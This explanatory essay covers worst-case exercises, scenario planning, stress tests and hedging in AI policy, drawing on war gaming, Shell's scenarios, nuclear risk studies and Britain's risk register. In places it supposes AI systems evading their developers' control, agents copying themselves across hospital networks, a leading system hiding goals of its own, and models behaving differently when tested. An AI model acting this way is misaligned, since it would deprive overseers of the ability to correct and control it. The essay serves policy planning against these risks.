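# Worst-case exercises and hedging in AI policy

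## What worst-case exercises and hedging are for

Worst-case exercises are structured ways of working through a severe event before it happens. Armies have run them for two centuries, and oil companies and civil ministries took them up later. In AI policy, governments, research institutes and AI companies run them to learn whether a law, a budget or an emergency plan would still work if AI systems caused serious harm. They go along with hedging, in which a government pays now for some protection against a future that may never arrive.

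A government might have to decide this year on a rule for powerful AI models while its advisers disagree about what such models will do in three years. The draft rule would require developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to pass outside safety tests before release. It would also restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter a copy. Some advisers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. They worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and nobody can readily stop or correct it. Others expect better versions of today's tools and worry that the rule will leave the market to a few large firms. The government cannot wait three years to see who was right, because by then the models will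 have been released and nobody can recall the open-weight ones.

### Known odds and deep uncertainty

If everyone knew the odds, the minister could settle the matter with arithmetic. Suppose, with invented figures, that the rule costs the economy £1 billion and prevents a loss of £20 billion if the bad future arrives. Expected-value reasoning multiplies each outcome by its probability, so the rule pays for itself if the bad future's probability is above 1/20, or 5 percent. An insurer can reason this way about house fires because it has records of many houses and fires. The minister has one adviser who says 1 percent, another who says 30 percent, and no record of past AGIs to check them against. Averaging the two estimates gives 15.5 percent, which supports the rule, but the recommendation looks clear only because the average hides the advisers' disagreement.

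*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study by Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), calls this kind of problem deep uncertainty, meaning that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, what probabilities to assign, or how to value the outcomes. All three difficulties apply to the AI rule. Advisers who accepted the same forecast of capabilities could still disagree about whether stronger models help attackers more than defenders, and so about what the rule would do. Some would also give up a lot of innovation for a small cut in the risk of catastrophe, while others would not.

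A single forecast is a poor basis for policy in these conditions, partly because a measure that officials tune to one expected future may fail in all the others. Lempert and colleagues also expect opposing sides to choose whatever probabilities support the positions they already hold, though they offer this as common sense and not as a measured result. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) adds that relying on predictions in these conditions can undermine trust as well as the decision.

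Wack (1985), who had directed scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, observed in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Because the world often stays as it was, people come to rely on forecasts, which then fail at the big shift, when people need them most. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Long-range forecasts have done worse. In 1964 two RAND researchers described the world of 2000 using Delphi, a method of polling experts anonymously over several rounds to bring their answers together. Lempert and colleagues count seven of the eight projections as failures, including mining on the Moon and a universal language.

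Critics picked these failures, and they had replacement methods to promote. Lempert and colleagues also concede that standard decision analysis is the only logically consistent way to choose when its assumptions hold. A further objection, familiar from climate policy, is that if experts withhold probabilities, less informed people will supply their own. So the minister has reason to keep asking for forecasts, but she should not let the choice of rule depend on one of them.

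### Four jobs and their tools

People who plan for bad outcomes do four different jobs: they imagine the outcomes, rehearse a response, test a measure, and choose among measures. Much of the confusion about AI exercises comes from treating the product of one job as the product of another.

The tool for imagining what could happen is the scenario, a consistent account of how events could unfold. Planners use scenarios to test plans, not to make predictions. One scenario for the AI rule might have criminals take an open-weight model, strip out its safeguards and use it to shut down hospital computers. Since anyone can always think of something worse, British risk planners work with a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of an event that they still consider plausible enough to prepare for. A good set of scenarios helps the minister consider more possibilities, but Lempert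 and colleagues point out that scenario planning offers no systematic way to compare policies, such as her draft rule and its alternatives.

To rehearse their response to a crisis, people meet for a tabletop exercise or a war game. In a tabletop exercise, they take the roles of decision-makers and talk through how they would respond to a fictional crisis as it develops. In a war game, the players have conflicting aims, and each one's decisions change the situation of the others. For example, a team playing criminals can watch what the team playing the ministry does and adapt. Afterwards the organisers write an after-action report, which records what the exercise showed and what should change. This often includes the playbook, the written plan for who does what in a given kind of crisis.

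Practitioners use these labels loosely. Zwarts and Palicka, in *Can wargaming help governments prepare?*, describe a "wargame" at RAND Europe in which players acted as policymakers and chose strict, moderate or minimal regulation for AI tools in healthcare, such as automatic transcription of doctors' visits. This is closer to a tabletop exercise, and about as near as a real exercise comes to the minister's problem. The players weighed safety, privacy and fair access, and typically agreed within minutes. Zwarts and Palicka conclude that regulation has to adapt to emerging risks. They may be right, but quick agreement is evidence of what the players preferred under time pressure, not of whether the rule they preferred would keep patients safe.

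That takes a stress test, which checks whether a plan, rule or institution still does its job under a specified severe scenario. For the draft AI rule, analysts would go through the hospital attack step by step. Did the rule cover this developer? Would the safety tests have caught a danger that appears only after someone removes the safeguards? Who could order a withdrawal, and what would the order achieve with copies already on thousands of machines? A rule that everybody at the table liked can do badly in such a test. This is worst-case analysis, which means judging a measure by how it performs if things go very badly, instead of by the expected or average outcome.

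A measure can pass its stress test and still cost too much, or do less than a cheaper alternative, so choosing among measures is a separate task. One way to compare them without agreed odds is by regret, the gap between what a measure achieves in a given future and what the best available measure would have achieved there. With the invented figures above, a minister who adopts the rule has a regret of £1 billion if the future is benign. If she does nothing and the bad future comes, her regret is £19 billion. Calculating these figures doesn't require probabilities, although someone still had to estimate the costs and decide which futures to count.

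The rule in that comparison is a hedge, a measure that gives something up now to limit the loss if an unwanted future arrives. The easiest hedge to defend is a no-regret measure, which is worth taking whichever of the considered futures comes about. Training hospital staff to work through a computer failure might qualify, since computers also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Other hedges are worth taking for their option value, which is what a government gains by keeping a choice open until it knows more. A law that lets the minister restrict open-weight releases later, without restricting them today, has option value. To prevent action from being put off indefinitely, the law can name a trigger, an observable condition fixed in advance that sets off an agreed action.

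### Where the methods came from

The war game is the oldest of the tools. In the late eighteenth century, German designers adapted chess to include infantry, cavalry and artillery so that it could teach young officers. In 1824 the younger Georg von Reisswitz, a Prussian artillery officer, combined dice, tables of combat results and an umpire. As the historian Jon Peterson explains in Asterisk's *Shall We Play a Game?*, players wrote orders as they would in the field, and the umpire worked out the result out of their sight and gave them a report, which could be that everyone was dead. Reisswitz didn't want the players to know the rules, so that they would feel a commander's uncertainty. According to Heinemann (2024), the chief of the Prussian general staff called it a school for war rather than a game.

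Foreign armies grew interested in Prussia's war game after Prussia defeated France in 1870–71. Peterson cannot think what evidence would show whether the game contributed to the victory. He also notes that the Germans played through their opening offensive of the First World War and got it entirely wrong. It is also hard to tell whether AI exercises help, because nobody can rerun a crisis without the rehearsal and compare the results.

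In the mid-1950s two divisions of RAND built rival games about the Cold War, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both from the archives. The mathematicians in one division wanted clear rules with predictable consequences. Their players could see one another's boards, and a table set the damage from a hydrogen bomb in advance, for instance at 30 percent of a country's population. Players used nuclear weapons in several of these games. In one, the American and Soviet players opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, running a fictional Middle East, then occupied both countries.

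The social scientists thought this ridiculous and designed a game with almost no fixed rules. Regional experts played governments, acting as they thought those governments would, and made their moves secretly through referees. A "Committee on Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of important people. They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round took a month, with three senior diplomats joining in and nearly everyone working on it full time. No round escalated to nuclear war. One participant recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

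The article attributes the restraint to realism, which made players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the two games also differed in their rules, their players and what each side could see, and there were only a handful of runs. It is safer to conclude that a game's outcome depends heavily on who builds and plays it, so nobody should treat it as a forecast of what real governments would do. The designers' own account of what the games were for also changed. In his original proposal, Herbert Goldhamer said he did not aim to test Cold War strategies quickly and effectively. A few years later, in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) listed testing strategy among the benefits, along with education and finding problems for research.

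The economist Thomas Schelling explained the value of games in a 1987 essay that Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020) quotes at length. Games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet propose in earnest. Schelling granted that ordinary analysis could in principle reach the same insights, but no person, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". Another player with different aims and knowledge will do some of those things unprompted. This is a reason to invite people who would try to get round the AI rule, such as a developer's lawyer or someone who breaks into computer systems for a living. Playing helps only as far as the players differ, and officials from one ministry will share most of their blind spots.

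Scenario planning has a separate history that also starts at RAND. In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, then a young defence analyst, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and strategy+business traces scenario planning to these stories. Wack knew Kahn's approach and tried it at Shell's French company around 1970. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would loosen its oil regulations, into four scenarios. These didn't help anyone make a decision because they only restated uncertainties that managers already recognised. Shell's planners made progress when they studied what each party to the oil market wanted. They calculated that Iran's reserves would start to shrink after about five years, which would give Iran a reason to stop expanding production and raise prices instead. According to Wack, this kind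 of work prepared Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

Management writers have retold that success ever since. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats the story as partly a myth that Wack and his disciple Peter Schwartz did much to spread. It also argues that the scenarios served Shell's interests by picturing a future in which a global oil company still had a respectable place. Early scenarios reached British and American policymakers and were meant to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. This doesn't make the scenarios wrong, but it is a good reason to ask who wrote a scenario about AI and what the writer sells.

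RAND's "Day After" exercises combined scenarios with role-play in a format that could be adapted to other subjects. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, gave teams scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or a third country, and had them work out policy responses. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, applied the method to attacks through computer networks, running the exercise six times between January and June 1995. Theirs is the closest precedent for AI because it dealt with a new technology that had no track record and that senior people had not thought about much.

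Participants widely agreed that someone in the president's office should take charge. They also liked an idea the designers had included in the exercise, a "minimum essential information infrastructure" to keep the country functioning under attack, but were unsure how to achieve it. Molander and colleagues therefore recommended a feasibility study, which would test the idea separately from the exercise that rehearsed it. They found no consensus on how grave the threat was, but participants almost always took the problem more seriously as the exercise went on. That could be because they learned something or because they had spent hours in an alarming story, and the exercise offered no way to tell which. RAND has since applied the format to AGI, as Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential*.

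### The order of work

A government that wants all four jobs done must first choose which bad outcomes to plan for, because it cannot prepare for every one. It then writes the chosen outcomes up as scenarios, as the UK government did for AI in 2026, and tests its proposed rule against them. Once it has a scenario worth playing and a draft response to try out, it can run exercises, and it must then decide how far to trust what the players did. It makes sense only after the exercises to compare measures across futures whose odds remain in dispute, and to decide which hedges to adopt, which options to keep open and which triggers to write into law. The minister has to check how much those hedges would hold back research and innovation, which was the first objection from half her advisers. Someone then has to put the results into a playbook, with named people and a budget, and check later whether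 anyone carried them out.

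## Choosing which bad outcomes to plan for

The minister has no single worst case to test her draft rule against. Criminals might shut down the computers of one hospital, of every hospital in the country, or of every hospital during a January power cut. She has to decide how severe an outcome to plan for, how plausible it must be, and how many outcomes her officials can handle. These decisions depend on one another because severe versions of an event are usually less likely than mild ones, and each additional scenario takes staff and money from the rest.

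A planner who prepares for outcomes that are too mild will have a plan that is inadequate for the real event, but one who prepares only for extreme outcomes can't tell good measures from bad. When the only scenario is human extinction, a restriction that slightly lowers its chance looks worth almost any sacrifice, and training hospital staff to work on paper instead of computers looks worthless. Maximin, the rule of picking the measure whose worst outcome is least bad, has the same weakness because its result depends on which outcomes the planner includes.

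### How Britain fixes a reasonable worst case

The British government publishes its method for assessing risks. Its National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The July 2026 edition contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, gives the fullest account of the method, and later editions keep its main features.

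Officials begin by asking experts inside and outside government which risks belong on the list. A department takes ownership of each risk and writes a scenario with expert help. It arrives at the reasonable worst case by discarding highly unlikely variations of the event. The published method sets no probability threshold for discarding a variation, so the department uses judgement. If two versions of an event would have very different effects or need very different preparations, the department writes a scenario for each. Flooding, for example, has separate scenarios for the coast, rivers and surface water.

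The department then estimates the chance that its scenario will happen at least once in a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for attacks, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. For a flood, analysts work from data and models. For an attack, they weigh how much somebody wants to carry it out, whether they could, and how vulnerable the targets are, and they turn that into a percentage as well. The percentage becomes a score:

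| Likelihood score | Chance of the scenario within the period |
|---|---|
| 5 | more than 25% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 1 | less than 0.2% |

Each step up the scale is roughly a fivefold increase in likelihood. The top band starts at only 25 percent because everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely.

The department measures impact by scoring harm from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. It then combines these into one score from 1 to 5. In the 2026 guide, the UK government adds that the most severe consequences count most towards the combined score. A month without working payment systems could therefore score high even if nobody died.

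Outside experts and specialists within government then challenge the figures. Officials rate their confidence in each score and plot the risk on a grid of likelihood against impact, with lines to show the uncertainty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives scores for several risks that were new in 2026. A cyber attack on water infrastructure has a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 other casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. The uncertainty is greater for a widespread digital outage, which has a likelihood of 1 percent to more than 25 percent and an impact ranging from moderate to catastrophic.

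Each score applies to a specific scenario, not to that type of event in general. If the department responsible for the water risk had described a milder attack, the likelihood score would have been higher and the impact score lower, so the dot would have moved even though the real risk was the same. Differences between two dots therefore partly reflect how severe a scenario each set of officials chose to write.

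The Cabinet Office's risk register covers a representative range of risks rather than everything that could go wrong, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of a service. By that standard, a minister planning for an attack on hospital computers doesn't need separate scenarios for criminals, a foreign state and a disgruntled employee if nurses would have to do the same things in each. Damage caused by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) that nobody can turn off would need its own scenario, because the people trying to end the incident would face a different problem, even if the nurses' work were the same.

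An agent of that kind also fits poorly into the method's division between malicious and non-malicious risks. There may be no human attacker, so officials would presumably treat the event as an accident and assess it over five years. But they assess attacks over two years because the threat changes quickly, and that reason applies at least as well to AI, since developers release new models every few months.

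### Whether loss of control is on the register

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next edition of the register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. The minister did not say whether it would (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science department kept a separate AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. He did not describe them or say how likely the department thought they were.

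The July 2026 edition kept AI among the chronic risks. The government defines acute risks as discrete events that need a sudden emergency response, and chronic risks as those that wear down the economy, security or way of life over years. It scores only acute risks on the grid, and covers 26 chronic risks in a separate document, *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). The 2026 guide lists AI alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and its discussion of AI does not mention loss of control. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), does not include loss of control among the additions it announces either, although several of them concern cyber attacks, which it links to the spread of AI.

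AI still affects the scored risks indirectly. Departments must show how chronic risks make their acute ones worse, and the guide's example is that AI can automate cyber attacks and let less skilled people launch them. So officials who plan for attacks on the water supply have to consider how attackers could use AI. The public register does not score loss of control over AI separately, and at most includes it in a long-term concern.

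The chronic label is reasonable for much of what worries people about AI. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) describes overlapping risks to jobs, the economy and social trust, and no emergency service can respond to a slow loss of trust. But if an agent broke into a hospital network and kept copying itself, that would be a discrete event needing a sudden response, which is how the government defines an acute risk. By October 2026 ministers were treating this kind of incident as one. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told the Commons that the government was developing plans to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), warned that such an incident could move faster and spread wider than those that governments are set up to handle.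 It also said that ministers would look at strengthening a cyber security bill, then before the House of Lords, to cover loss-of-control risk in essential services.

Uncertainty about its likelihood is the best excuse for leaving loss of control off the grid, but it doesn't fully explain the omission. If one adviser said 1 percent and another said 30 percent, the range would stretch from the bottom of band 3 into band 5, which is no wider than the range the government printed for a digital outage. Publishing a scenario would also let outsiders dispute how far the agent spreads, how long it runs and who is supposed to stop it. While the scenarios are kept in a departmental register, the hospital managers who would have to cope with such an event have less to plan from.

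### The wrong pandemic

Scoring a risk highly doesn't guarantee a good plan for it either. Britain had ranked a pandemic among its gravest risks for years before Covid-19. Its 2017 public risk register described an influenza pandemic in which up to half the population fell ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people died. A separate entry for emerging infectious diseases, based on outbreaks such as SARS and Ebola, described several thousand people falling ill and up to 100 dying. Covid-19 fell under this second entry. In January 2023, a peer opening a House of Lords debate recalled being told to expect up to 100 deaths from a coronavirus pandemic, and put the actual toll by then at about 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

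The influenza scenario was therefore severe enough, since its upper end was more than three times as deadly as the pandemic had been by the time of that debate, but it planned for the wrong kind of event. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners assumed that influenza would spread whatever anyone did, so they prepared to cope with the sick and the dead and gave little thought to slowing the disease. Mass testing, contact tracing, border controls, lockdowns and the cost of lockdowns had no real place in the plan. The government had a single pandemic strategy, dating from 2011, and largely abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. The Inquiry also found that officials had failed to act on lessons from earlier exercises.

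The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) explains that the government expected a plan for influenza to overlap considerably with a plan for any other airborne disease. The same reasoning, that risks with common consequences can share a plan, keeps the register short. It has some merit, since arrangements for staff absence carry over from one respiratory disease to another. It failed because planners had grouped diseases by the harm they do rather than by what might stop them.

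The Inquiry recommended that the UK government and the devolved administrations stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. It said they should assess a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to deal with its effects, and analyse how several risks might combine. It also said assessments should cover long-term risks, the effects on vulnerable people and the country's actual capacity to respond.

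In reply, the UK government reported in June 2025 that it had already reformed its assessment extensively and accepted that it had to go further. The Cabinet Office reported in 2026 that pandemic planning had since widened from influenza to all five routes by which diseases spread, including insect bites and contaminated food. The government also promised "multiple and varied scenarios" in the 2025 register. Even so, the headline entry in 2026 is one scenario for an unknown pathogen, with a catastrophic impact, a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent and symptoms in up to half the population, the same proportion the influenza plan used. According to the guide, the true figure could be higher or lower, but the government still describes severity in public with one number.

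A government that planned only for criminals using an open-weight AI model could repeat the influenza mistake. It would assume there is a culprit to arrest and that the attack stops when the police find the computers. Neither assumption holds if an agent acts on its own and runs on machines in several countries.

### An American duty to describe the worst case

American officials had a different problem, because their rules required a worst case but barely limited how far they had to go in imagining one. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, issued regulations for cases in which an agency lacked important information and could not get it, or could get it only at exorbitant cost. If the agency wanted to go ahead anyway,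 its study had to include a "worst case analysis", with some indication of how probable the worst case was.

Courts enforced this duty. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court considered plans for an oil port at Galveston, Texas. The Army Corps of Engineers had left out the possibility that a supertanker would lose its entire cargo in the bay, because it thought this too remote. The court ordered the Corps to analyse it. Environmental groups welcomed such rulings because an agency may prefer not to discuss a remote disaster. Agencies complained that a determined opponent could always imagine something worse than the case they had analysed.

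In 1986 the Council replaced the requirement with a test based on the strength of the evidence for an outcome rather than its severity. Agencies had to say what information was missing, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects on that basis. They still had to consider catastrophic effects of low probability, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on pure conjecture and stayed "within the rule of reason".

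The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had approved a ski resort in Washington State, and opponents said that it should have analysed the worst case for a herd of mule deer. The Court unanimously held that the act had never required a worst-case analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had been entitled to change its rule. It accepted the Council's argument that the old rule distorted decisions by overemphasising highly speculative harms.

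Neither version binds agencies across the government today. The Council withdrew all its regulations under the act, effective April 2025, and left each agency to its own procedures. The act remains in force, and under a 2023 amendment agencies must cover "reasonably foreseeable" effects.

The 1986 wording is still a good filter for AI scenarios if the minister applies it to each link in the scenario. Criminals already shut down hospital computers, and people already strip safeguards from open-weight models, so there is firm evidence for both of those links in the hospital scenario. A scenario in which an AI system takes permanent control of a country has some links with evidence behind them and others with very little. It can still be considered, but its writer should mark the links that rest on conjecture so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on them.

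### From credible accidents to probabilities

Over two decades, nuclear regulators twice changed how they chose which accidents to plan for. In 1957, Congress was deciding who would pay for a reactor accident, because private insurers would not cover the full cost. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a damage estimate known as WASH-740. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory assumed that a reactor about 30 miles from a city released half of its radioactive fission products in unfavourable weather. They estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and up to $7 billion in property damage, but had no sound way to calculate how likely such an accident was. Congress then limited the industry's total liability to $560 million.

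When the Commission had the study updated in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, the estimate rose to as many as 45,000 deaths. The Commission didn't release the update until 1973. It couldn't refute the figure, and without a probability it couldn't say how seriously people should take it.

When licensing nuclear plants, regulators relied on the maximum credible accident, the worst accident that experts considered believable. This was usually a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. An applicant had to show that the plant's safety systems and containment building would keep the radiation dose at the edge of the site below a limit. Engineers liked having something definite to design against. But accidents judged not credible received much less attention, and nobody could say exactly which accidents those were. In 1967 the British safety expert F. R. Farmer argued that no logical boundary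 separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He proposed that regulators consider the whole range of accidents, and accept larger releases of radiation only if they were expected to happen less often.

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 and led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, tried to put numbers on that range. It used event trees, which begin with a fault and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. It also used fault trees, which work backwards from a failed system to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause the failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, that emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and that the containment then fails one time in 10. Multiplying along the branch gives a major release once in a million years. This result is right only if each figure already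 takes account of the failures before it. If the broken pipe also floods the cooling pumps, emergency cooling will fail far more often than one time in 100.

Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They also found that small leaks, routine disturbances and operator errors contributed more to the danger than the giant pipe break that had dominated licensing. A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling.

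So the study had overstated the certainty of its totals but correctly identified where to look. AI planners can use the same kind of trees, because working out which failures would have to occur, and in what order, is useful even without numbers. But they have much less data for estimating the probability of each branch than the nuclear analysts, who had records of how often pumps, valves and generators break. Unlike a valve, an AI system may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

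### Where to draw the line for AI

California has written a severity threshold into law. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber attack or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

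Fifty-one deaths would count as "moderate" on the British register, as would $1 billion in damage at recent exchange rates. British officials use their scale to divide attention among pandemics, floods and wars. California has reason to set a low threshold, because it uses it to decide which dangers a company must examine in advance, and a lower one covers more of them. SB 53's threshold for incident reports is lower still. A loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury counts as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to the state. But because the definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, it leaves a gap. A model that helped with 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting it.

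A death toll also leaves out how long an incident lasts and whether anyone can end it, which matters a great deal for loss of control. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben, Ortega and colleagues at Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, plotted 12 loss-of-control scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the situation would be to end. From this they built a scale with three grades. "Deviation" covers unwanted behaviour with limited harm, "bounded" loss of control causes serious harm that people can still contain, and "strict" loss of control leaves people no realistic way to regain control.

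Persistence makes the plot useful for writing an emergency plan. A response team can shorten a bounded incident, so rehearsing one makes sense. By definition, the team can do little about a strict one, so money for that outcome has to go into prevention. Unlike the British grid, the plot has no axis for likelihood, so two scenarios can sit side by side even if one is a thousand times more probable. Stix and colleagues also had to place each scenario from a description of something that hasn't happened. The plot can help the minister pick scenarios that differ from one another, but not decide how much to spend on each.

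Planners can also ask a larger group of people. MIT researchers surveyed 272 experts on AI risks in 2026. A group that size keeps one person with unusual views from swaying the result, but it is not a random sample, because nobody has a list of all AI experts to draw from. People who work on AI risk may have chosen the subject because they already thought the danger was large, and people who build AI products have reasons to think it small, so the makeup of the group matters more than its size. Agreement among the experts would be a good reason to put an outcome on the list, but a weaker reason to believe any particular probability, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

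### Putting a price on hypothetical disasters

In August 2026 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, proposed pricing hypothetical AI disasters the way American insurers price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers had to learn this after 11 September 2001, when they faced tens of billions of dollars in claims for a kind of event their records barely covered. Many stopped insuring against terrorism. Congress brought them back with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares very large losses.

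The insurers still needed to know how much they could lose, so modelling firms gave them specified attacks to analyse. An analyst might assume that a truck bomb of a given size explodes outside a particular office tower. Engineering models show how the damage falls with distance. The analyst draws rings around the bomb, adds up the insured buildings and workers in each, applies the expected share of damage and gets a total. The analyst can do this without knowing whether anyone will plant the bomb, and the result can show an insurer that it has, for example, too many policies on one street. Estimating how often attacks will happen is a separate job that depends much more on expert opinion.

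For the hospital scenario, an analyst would list the hospitals that use the affected software, estimate how many days each would be without it, and add up the cost of cancelled operations, repairs and deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that the total is £2 billion, and that training staff to work without computers would halve it at a cost of £5 million a year. The training then pays for itself if the chance of such an attack is above 0.5 percent a year. An adviser who puts the chance at 1 percent and one who puts it at 30 percent can both support the training, so estimating the cost can settle some arguments even when people disagree about the odds. The estimate also shows whether the loss would fall on the developer, the hospitals or the taxpayer, which helps in deciding who should carry insurance.

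The whole figure is conditional on the scenario. An estimate of "£2 billion if this happens" is not evidence that it will happen, but people tend to drop the "if" when they repeat the number. The WASH-740 estimate had the same problem. The analogy with terrorism is also weaker for the AI risks that worry people most. Engineers know a lot about blast, and a truck bomb damages only a few streets. How far an AI agent would spread depends on what it can do, who notices and how well they respond, and analysts who disagree about those things could produce loss estimates a hundred times apart for the same opening event. A market premium for AI cover would not necessarily reveal the true risk either. Terrorism premiums don't, because the federal government takes on part of the largest losses and charges insurers nothing for it in advance.

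## Building scenarios and walking a proposal through them

After choosing a bad outcome, the minister's officials need to build a scenario around it before they can test the draft rule. "Criminals shut down hospital computers" doesn't specify which models exist by then, who supplies them or how much hospitals depend on them, and the rule could succeed or fail on any of those points. A scenario fills in these details. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explains one way to write a set of scenarios. The office, which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, built five AI scenarios in 2023 and replaced them in June 2026.

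### From 32 combinations to five futures

The 2023 team began by listing critical uncertainties, factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI but that nobody can predict well. It settled on five: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

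Thirty-two scenarios are too many to work with, and some of the combinations make no sense. To find the ones that do, the team used morphological analysis, a way of working out which values of several variables can occur together. Analysts compare outcomes in pairs instead of judging whole futures. Five uncertainties form ten pairs, and each pair can combine in four ways, so there are 40 comparisons to make. If the team had decided, for example, that barely capable AI could not also be in use throughout the economy, that one judgement would have removed eight of the 32 futures, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. Checks like this left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The team wrote those up as full narratives.

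The pruning saves a lot of work, but a wrong judgement about one pair removes a quarter of the possible futures before anyone has written about them. Britain's pandemic planners made a mistake of this kind when they assumed that nobody could slow a respiratory disease. The vote also selected for variety, so the five remaining scenarios are not the five most likely. The Government Office for Science says in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the published version of the 2023 work, that it consulted more than 70 experts but may have missed some evidence because it had to finish in time for the AI Safety Summit that November.

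### What changed in 2026

For the update, the Government Office for Science kept the method and rewrote the evidence. Reviewers had pointed out problems with the uncertainties, so it separated the effect on jobs from the question of how widely people use AI, which made six. It also moved constraints such as shortages of computing power from the heading of access to that of capability, and renamed safety "security". Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty:

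| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scale runs between the plausible extremes for 2030, so a 1 for capability still means AI well beyond that of mid-2026. The scores are also rough. The office gives Slow Burn a 3 for access in the narrative but a 2 in an annex.

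In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI does less harm and less good than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones and attackers outpace defenders. AI matches an average person at most intellectual tasks in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. Most people keep their jobs in Augmented Growth, but in Transformation Economy two American companies take nearly the whole market and British unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, countries race one another, and the leading system hides goals of its own while it runs critical services.

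Augmented Growth had no counterpart in 2023, when the office deliberately left out largely favourable futures. Including it makes the test fairer, because almost any precaution looks worthwhile when every scenario goes badly. Still, none of the five scenarios combines very capable AI with low adoption, which the office says could happen if, for example, laws or costs kept people from using it.

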